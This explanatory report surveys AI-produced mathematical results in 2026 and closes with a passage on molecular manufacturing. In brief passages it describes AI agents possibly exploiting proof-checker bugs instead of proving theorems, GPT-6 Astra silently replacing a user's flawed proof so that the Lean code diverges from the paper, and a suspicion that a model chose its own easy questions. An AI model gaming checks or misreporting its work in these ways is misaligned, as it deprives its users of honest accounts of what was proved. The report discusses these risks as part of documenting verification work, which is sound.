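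Mathematicians detect a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating it, but there is nothing similar to differentiate for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetition with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another in a different setting. The blogger thezvi reproduces much of Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified problem and steered the work to the right setting for them. Claude then suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge expects that suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

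Reports disagree about who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length, while Maier credits Claude with both. In the quoted passage, Alpöge writes that the earlier ideas "led us" to the chain and credits Claude only with its length. He admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them may make no sense.

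Alpöge's account is so far the main evidence about the division of labour, and he works for the company that sells Claude. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) calls him perhaps the best at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of that is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. Either way, a specialist guided the work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of this work with the results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

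### What the 17 million lines contain

Alpöge published only Lean code, without a paper. Maier reports that volunteers who unpacked it counted 175,187 files and roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but found no comments. Mathlib, by comparison, has 8,322 files. If the work began on 6 October, the code grew by nearly 400,000 lines a day, so Claude must have written almost all of it.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, divides the argument into 14 components with three main jobs. The hardest part uses the theta lifts to show that a certain weighted sum over primes cannot rise much above √x. This bound is one-sided and holds only over certain ranges, each running from some number Y to Y^1.5, but such ranges exist arbitrarily far out. The next part shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually make the sum exceed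 that bound in one of those ranges, so no such zero exists. The proof finishes with a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs every non-trivial zero with real part below 1/2 with one above 1/2, so there are none below 1/2 either.

Alpöge wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. This figure may not have been serious, since IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about it. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that the start-up Axiom Math used AI agents to turn a reference work of about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of Lean. At that ratio, Alpöge's code would correspond to only about 8,000 pages. This estimate is rough, because two machine-written archives may differ greatly in wordiness, but even 8,000 pages would be far more than referees could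 examine in the usual way.

### Checking the proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. They were whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in the proof's favour in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared "full confidence" in it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a detailed log of his own tests, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

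Alpöge took the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis from Mathlib rather than writing it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is a technicality. The zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires a function to return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns one.

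When a Lean file is compiled, the elaborator expands its shortcuts and the result goes to the kernel. In Sutherland's run, all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the release, and dozens of other people soon got the same result. He also checked that the Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which ruled out a doctored copy with an easier definition of the hypothesis.

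A file can also present a theorem under a famous name but prove something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file, which contains the statements to be proved, imports only Mathlib and leaves the proofs blank. A tool called comparator then tests whether the submitted theorems match the challenge. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* recommends comparator for cases such as prize competitions, where someone may have reason to cheat. Lean files can run other code while they compile, so comparator compiles them in a sealed-off environment and exports the proof as plain data before checking it. Comparator and a second tool both showed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem exactly matched Mathlib's.

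Every proof rests on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and an author could assume the conclusion by adding it as an extra axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Sutherland's list has only the three standard ones. Under these axioms, two statements count as equal if each implies the other, related objects can be treated as equal (as 1/2 and 2/4 are equal fractions), and a member can be picked from any non-empty collection. The list would also reveal unfinished steps, because Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof but records that as an extra axiom.

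The last danger is that a bug in the kernel might make it accept a false proof. Programmers have therefore written independent checkers, some in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share the same bug. Sutherland's log recorded results on the evening of 20 November.

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | All 175,187 files, one at a time | Accepted |
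| Lean's own kernel | The whole exported proof in one run | Still running |
| nanoda, written in Rust | The whole exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | The whole exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | All files, one at a time | Accepted, five of them after Sutherland raised a time limit |

Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people had found a spate of them in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some worried that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead. Breitner has never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote the proof checker con-leche partly in response to the worry. It comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent.

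The record has two small flaws. The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but menow.fr reports that Sutherland's log showed some full runs still in progress the following afternoon. This matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, who repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo, also both used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run them. But Claude Code only started the checkers, and anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and run them without it. The chance of an undetected logical error now seems extremely small.

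### What the checks cannot show

A proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Lean's whole numbers, for example, start at zero, and 2 − 3 comes out as 0, so a careless formal statement can be true for reasons unrelated to the original problem. Experts had to read the definition of the Riemann hypothesis to check that it was right. There is also indirect evidence that it is. Volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with earlier Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, a limit on how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. Mathematicians have long known that this inequality is equivalent to the hypothesis, so it would be surprising if a faulty definition led to it.

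The archive also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Headlines that call this the "generalised" hypothesis can mislead, because mathematicians often use that name for a still unproved claim about much broader families of functions.

The checkers also cannot show why the theorem is true, and Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem he still had slight doubts about. The team verified and simplified his proof without fully understanding it (Lean FRO, 2026), but Scholze had written it himself and could discuss it with them. For the Riemann hypothesis, people have to work backwards from the code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the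 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright, and relies on the Lean code for the rest. A shortened version of the Lean proof had appeared by 25 November, so a shorter explanation may follow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment that thezvi quotes, argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The cost and speed of the test matter as much as its certainty. A clinical trial can give a fairly definite answer about a drug, but nobody could run trials on thousands of bad guesses. These methods should transfer best to tasks such as writing software, where a computer can run the tests.

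### The Clay Institute's prize

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, has offered $1 million each since 2000. According to Techno-Science (2026), the rules require that a solution appear in a suitable publication, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. A computer check alone is not enough. According to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, the rules allow several people to share a prize and do not mention AI.

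In December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. IBTimes Australia adds that no journal had yet published a complete account that people could read. The two-year wait had therefore not begun, and the institute could not consider an award before December 2028.

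## Which open problems AI has solved, and what the solutions are worth

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of many open problems that AI systems tackled in 2026. The run began with a mistaken claim in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published research that Bloom had missed. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the posts about it disappeared, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

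Finding those papers was still useful. The mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that AI's most immediate use in his field was for tedious jobs such as literature searches. Over the next 14 months, the claims became much larger.

| Date | Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Solutions to ten Erdős problems | Withdrawn, because the solutions were already in print |
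| May 2026 | Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | Leading mathematicians accept it |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Reported; direct calculation can confirm it |
| 8 September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations | Passed Lean's check; some call it a loophole |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on open problems | Three withdrawn; Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
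| 26 October | Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions | Public; experts are studying it |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Passed Lean's check, according to two companies; human review under way |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory exists | Proof not public |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Passed Lean's check |
| 30 November | Quantum attack on new encryption standards | Passed Lean's check; no practical threat |

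### The first new results

One way to rule out retrieval is to set problems whose answers nobody has published. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians did this with First Proof, ten research problems from their own work. OpenAI solved about five and withdrew a claim to have solved another, as Harvey (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one centimetre apart. A row of points one centimetre apart gives n − 1 pairs. A carefully scaled square grid gives somewhat more, and Erdős thought that no arrangement could do much better. He conjectured that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The disproof shows that for some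 exponent above 1, arbitrarily large sets of points break this limit. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, called the result a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. By August the disproof had inspired further work, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented ten more results.

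The counterexample reported in July is to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about functions made from polynomials. One such function turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² undoes it. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a function stretches or shrinks space near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture, from 1939, is that every polynomial function whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. A counterexample is much easier to check than to find, because checking only requires calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which makes an inverse impossible.

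### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

Here u is the velocity at each point and p is the pressure. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up the forces on it, which are friction within the fluid (of strength ν), differences in pressure, and any external force f, such as a spoon stirring a cup.

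Friction calms a fluid, but the fluid's own motion can concentrate energy in ever smaller and faster swirls. If friction doesn't stop this, the speed becomes infinite at some moment, which mathematicians call a blow-up. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the equations would no longer describe it. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time, but nobody could show whether it stays smooth forever.

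The Clay Institute offers its prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a smooth flow with no external force stays smooth forever, either in infinite space or in a repeating pattern. Under statements C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

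The external force makes part of the task easy, because anyone can choose a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. Normally that force would also become infinite, which isn't allowed. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand, speeding up as it shrinks. The acceleration, pressure and friction terms all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. The energy stays finite because the fast region is shrinking. If the speed in a region doubles while its volume falls to an eighth, its kinetic energy halves.

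Most experts leave out the external force, f, when they state the problem, because they had assumed it made no difference. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, the proof depends on the force so heavily that it may not extend to a fluid without it, and some mathematicians may therefore say that OpenAI used a loophole. The official wording allows the force, so the problem as posed is solved. Nobody yet knows whether a fluid with friction can blow up without an external force. OpenAI's agents proved that such a blow-up can occur for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no friction.

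### Ten thousand agents

On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the unsolved ones. The agents used a model that OpenAI had started training four days earlier. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth solutions always exist (statements A and B of the official problem), and others that they sometimes don't (C and D). Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

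The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 13 million per agent. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. All the attempts together used about 300 billion tokens, and OpenAI did not claim that any of them solved another Millennium problem.

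NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) gives an estimated cost, at OpenAI's public prices, of about $6 million to $10 million for the solution and $15 million to $20 million for the whole effort. Both figures are many times the $1 million prize, which OpenAI says it does not intend to claim.

### The dispute over credit

The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge worked for Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster in a personal capacity. They had taken up "forcing", a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for making solutions to the equations blow up through the external force f. On 15 August, they proved with the help of language models that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under such a force.

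Buckmaster published this result on the night of 7 September with a statement alleging that word of their method had reached OpenAI, which then concentrated on forcing and completed the work. Scientific American reports his account of a phone call with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, and a colleague. Buckmaster says they offered him authorship of the Navier–Stokes paper but wanted to exclude Alpöge. He alleges that when he threatened to tell the media, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He and Alpöge had been using Codex, and he says Bubeck would not tell him whether OpenAI had trained the model on users' data.

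Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It concedes that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might have helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

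The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Buckmaster told NPR that there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that OpenAI knew more than it admitted. However, OpenAI's agents were trying all four statements, so some would have considered an external force anyway, and OpenAI's Euler result does not use one. Still, OpenAI started because of a rumour, and learning that a problem is within reach is valuable in itself. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to fall. Buckmaster insists that the key ideas belong to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider problem of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

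### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

The Lean code compiled, so mathematicians generally believe the Navier–Stokes theorem. OpenAI also published a 166-page paper, but the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper with the Lean code and finds mismatches.

One step in the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives, or rates of change, by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper also proves that the problem has at most one solution, because otherwise a second solution might stay smooth while the first blows up. At one step of that proof, the Lean code uses a different argument and reaches a different bound.

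An example in the same study shows how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a proof of this based on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, but the user's proof was still wrong. A system that revises its code until Lean accepts it may repair or replace the original argument.

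Bastounis and colleagues do not say that OpenAI's paper contains an error. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If both are right, the theorem is proved, but Lean has not fully checked the argument in the paper.

### The 722 manuscripts

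On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the main claims. One is a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another is an answer to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. A third is a result about where the zeta function has no zeros, which the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made obsolete six weeks later.

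The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought the company should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that in late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs and the number of reported withdrawals was still three. Andrew Sutherland, who tested the Riemann proof, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

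Specialists disagree about the quality of the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in number theory and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw cited other people's work better than before. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas said the release began a new era.

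### How often AI systems fail

OpenAI produced the 722 manuscripts by giving its model roughly 4,000 problems. The model answered about 9% of them if each family of results answers one problem, or about 18% if each manuscript does. Neither figure is a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, and the manuscripts include partial solutions. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would show what kinds of problem the model can't solve.

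Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tries to measure this from outside. It argues in *About FrontierMath* that impressive results are hard to interpret without a "denominator", a fixed list of problems against which to count the successes. One of its lists, FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 of Erdős's problems. Epoch has run five models on it, and the best solved two on a fixed budget.

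A score of 2 out of 68 doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because OpenAI chose its own problems, used a model that nobody outside the company can test, and had no outside limit on computing power. Epoch AI's score is better evidence of how AI performs when someone else picks the problems and limits the computing power. Epoch warns that Erdős's problems don't represent all of mathematics, and that future models may have read the solutions during training. It can correct for the second issue by leaving out problems that were solved before a model's training data ended.

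### The claims of 26 October

At the end of October OpenAI announced three more results. The one with the most consequences for computer science concerns 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some way of making each variable true or false satisfies all of them. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations. Good algorithms avoid trying every one, but in the worst case each extra variable still multiplies the time they need. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that algorithms cannot bring this factor arbitrarily close to 1.

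If the hypothesis is false, there are algorithms with a factor as close to 1 as one likes. With 100 variables, a factor of 1.3, roughly that of the best earlier methods, multiplies the time by about 250 billion, while a factor of 1.01 multiplies it by less than three. But an algorithm with a small factor can still need a huge fixed amount of computation. The new approach needs so much computing power that it has little practical use for now, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The approach also doesn't settle P versus NP, a Millennium problem that concerns a much stricter standard of speed.

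Anthropic announced a nearly identical disproof within hours, and both companies say their models found the disproofs on 16 October. Two separate discoveries and two Lean checks make a basic mistake unlikely. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, are helping to organise a review. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed the hypothesis. Many of these papers show that some task has no fast algorithm if the hypothesis holds. That reasoning is still valid, but it no longer shows that the task is hard.

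The Kakeya conjecture is about sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero area in a plane, but it is conjectured to be two-dimensional by the measures used for fractals, and a set in n-dimensional space to be n-dimensional. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case, and Wang won a Fields Medal in 2026 largely for that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. OpenAI claims to have proved a 1991 conjecture by Christopher Sogge about how waves smooth out when averaged over time. A proof of Sogge's conjecture would also prove the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026).

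OpenAI also says that its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists mathematically, meaning that its equations define a consistent object. Physicists already use the theory successfully, but nobody had shown this. To win the Clay Institute's prize, a proof must also establish a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. OpenAI has given the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, who want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until others can read it, there is little reason to count the existence question as solved.

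### Objections and replies

Many mathematicians who think these results are correct still object to how AI companies produce and publish them. In a statement on 11 September, 25 Fields medallists criticised the "misaligned goals" of the companies and the mathematical community. James Maynard of Oxford, who signed it, told NPR that Navier–Stokes could have shown how well people and AI can work together, but had become a "scrappy, messy battle". Infobae reports more than 8,000 signatures on a joint statement complaining that OpenAI had left no time for proper writing or citation.

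OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help review and publish results, though the group has no say over how fast the company pursues them. On 29 September the group recommended more openness about how companies obtain their results. The release a week later included summaries of some of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing power used, but not the prompts. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The company says it wants to speed up mathematics and will pay for workshops and conferences on the results. It also promises better explanations and citations, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

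Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* describes how OpenAI tried asking outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to study the October results. Critics objected that a private company was choosing its own reviewers. The secrecy around the Yang–Mills proof also drew complaints, because errors are more likely to survive when few people can look for them. OpenAI has been criticised both for publishing too much at once and for publishing too little. These complaints are compatible, since the critics mainly want fewer results with enough information to check and understand them.

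Several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suspect the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the success rate means less, because a model could pick questions it was likely to answer. But posing good questions is also part of mathematical research.

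### Solving problems and making discoveries

Besides finding answers, mathematicians invent concepts and decide which questions are worth asking. They also value proofs for their ideas, which often help with other problems. Maynard says the Navier–Stokes proof has so far yielded very little human understanding. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo says a researcher's thought process is often more valuable than the solution. He worries that AI will take over solving problems and leave people to verify and explain the solutions "until next year", when AI may take over that work too.

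Still, it would be odd to deny that these systems have made discoveries. Most computer scientists who relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis believed it, and they have now learned that it is very probably false. Obscure proofs are not new either. A 1963 proof by Walter Feit and John Thompson filled an entire journal issue of more than 250 pages and became a foundation for later work on symmetry. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks that the Navier–Stokes proof could also help his field after "some serious re-writing".

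AI may help rewrite proofs more clearly. Students at the California Institute of Technology had planned a 40-hour contest, the Mathathon, in which teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. About 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it because they feared it would produce many poor papers. After talks that Tao helped arrange, the students and their critics agreed to look for clearer proofs of old results instead.

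Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), has predicted an era of "big mathematics" in which people do the creative parts of huge projects and AI does most of the technical work. The Navier–Stokes effort already departed from that division, because agents found the construction as well as working out the details. There is much less public evidence that AI can start a new field or find a question that changes an old one. Doing so would be closer to Hassabis's test of rediscovering relativity, and solving many problems doesn't show that AI can do it.

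### What the theorems do for technology

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. So far most of these theorems have had little practical effect. Engineers used the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft for a century without knowing whether the solutions could blow up. Buckmaster thinks a deeper understanding of the equations could eventually improve models of turbulence and lift, but that depends on people learning something from the proof. Impagliazzo expects that the failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis will immediately affect almost no one outside his field, but Williams thinks it may lead to much more efficient ways of computing.

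New mathematics can affect cryptographers directly. Engineers can usually test a design without a proof that it works, but cryptographers can't test whether someone will one day find a fast way to break a code. Many governments and companies are switching to encryption that should resist future quantum computers. The main new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

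In July Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The American standards agency NIST then dropped HAWK as a candidate, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026). This is the clearest practical effect of any result described here, and it came from finding a flaw before people depended on the design.

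On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers on lattices. One describes a quantum attack on the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA that is faster than earlier methods when the keys are enormous, but far slower than existing attacks at the sizes people use. A panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions of the standards (Martin 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. Lean has checked the proofs, but only AI models have compared the formal statements with the papers, so the kind of mismatch that Hansen's team found is possible here too.

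The attack exploits extra regularity that designers build into some lattices to make encryption faster. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in those lattices and more in irregular ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether it could ever become practical. It advises organisations to keep switching to the new standards and to combine methods based on different mathematics, so an attacker would have to break both.

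## Molecular manufacturing: the design and the objections to it

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to make products using machines that guide molecules to chosen positions. Chemists already build complicated molecules, but they mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. K. Eric Drexler, who also calls the proposal atomically precise manufacturing, wants machines to bring molecules together one pair at a time, so that each bond forms where the designer wants it. Nobody has built such a machine, and no program can check the design as Lean checks a proof, so people have argued about it for forty years mostly from calculations.

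Molecular manufacturing attracts interest because of the products people hope to make with it. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) predicts materials more than 50 times as strong as steel of the same weight, and a Boeing 747 weighing one-fiftieth as much as the existing plane. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists Drexler's main performance claims, including factories that could double the stock of industrial equipment in less than three hours.

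### The assembler of 1986

In 1981 Drexler proposed designing proteins to act as molecular machines that would hold reactive groups of atoms in exact positions. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described a more ambitious device called an assembler (passage reprinted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). The assembler looks like a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a molecular tape, and conveyors bring in energy and raw material. The arm puts pieces in place "atom by atom (or group by group)", and each one bonds on contact.

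Drexler estimated the arm's speed from its size. Because it is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, its tip has far less distance to cover. It can swing back and forth about fifty million times as often, which would make a million movements a second slow for it.

With the right tape, an assembler could build another assembler. Drexler thought that a device with several arms and a simple computer would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and he assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as bacteria in good conditions. The copies would also make copies, so the number would double every 1,000 seconds:

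number of devices = 2^(time in seconds / 1,000)

At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, ten hours allows 36 doublings, and 2^36 is about 69 billion. If the devices are mostly carbon, together they would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. But their total weight would pass a ton after about 18 hours, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day".

The calculation assumes that a self-copying device exists and has enough material, energy and cooling, so it is not evidence that one can exist. The result depends little on copying speed, because devices that took a day to copy themselves would still reach a total mass of a ton in about two months.

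Accuracy matters more. MIT Technology Review says that building a machine with a billion atoms in exact places requires fewer than one error per billion operations. A chemist is pleased when 99% of a reaction's ingredients turn into the right product. Ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, make perhaps one mistake in 10,000. At that rate, a billion-atom device would have 100,000 mistakes. At one error in a billion, about 37% of copies would be perfect, and if only the perfect ones worked, there would be about 80,000 devices after ten hours instead of 69 billion. At ten times that error rate, almost no copies would be perfect. Cells do copy DNA with about one error in a billion, but they rely on elaborate error correction.

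### The factory of 1992

Drexler worked out a more detailed design in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), and expanded it into a book, *Nanosystems* (1992). The book's central machine is a factory that could stand on a desk, with a sealed vacuum inside. Large numbers of tiny devices are fixed in place there, and many of them repeat a single operation on parts that pass by on conveyors.

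The smallest devices join molecules into blocks, larger devices join those blocks into bigger ones, and so on up to the finished product. Drexler calls this convergent assembly. If each piece is made of a thousand smaller pieces, only ten levels separate a car from molecules, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

The foundation Open Philanthropy interviewed Drexler in January 2015. One of the two interviewers was Dario Amodei, then its scientific adviser. In *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler said that *Engines of Creation* covered a wider range of possibilities than *Nanosystems* and used a less conservative standard of proof. *Nanosystems* argues for factories that use fewer raw materials and make fewer products.

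In Drexler's example of the factory's speed, a conveyor carries molecules one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart at 10 centimetres a second, so a device could perform 100 million reactions a second. He reduced this to one million to allow for everything else the factory has to do, and concluded that a metre-sized factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. The later design therefore keeps the explosive growth of his 1986 design, a device that floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself. But a factory bolted to the floor would need people to supply it and to want a second one.

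### One step of mechanosynthesis

Both designs rely on mechanosynthesis, which means forming or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. MIT Technology Review describes a way to add two carbon atoms to a diamond surface.

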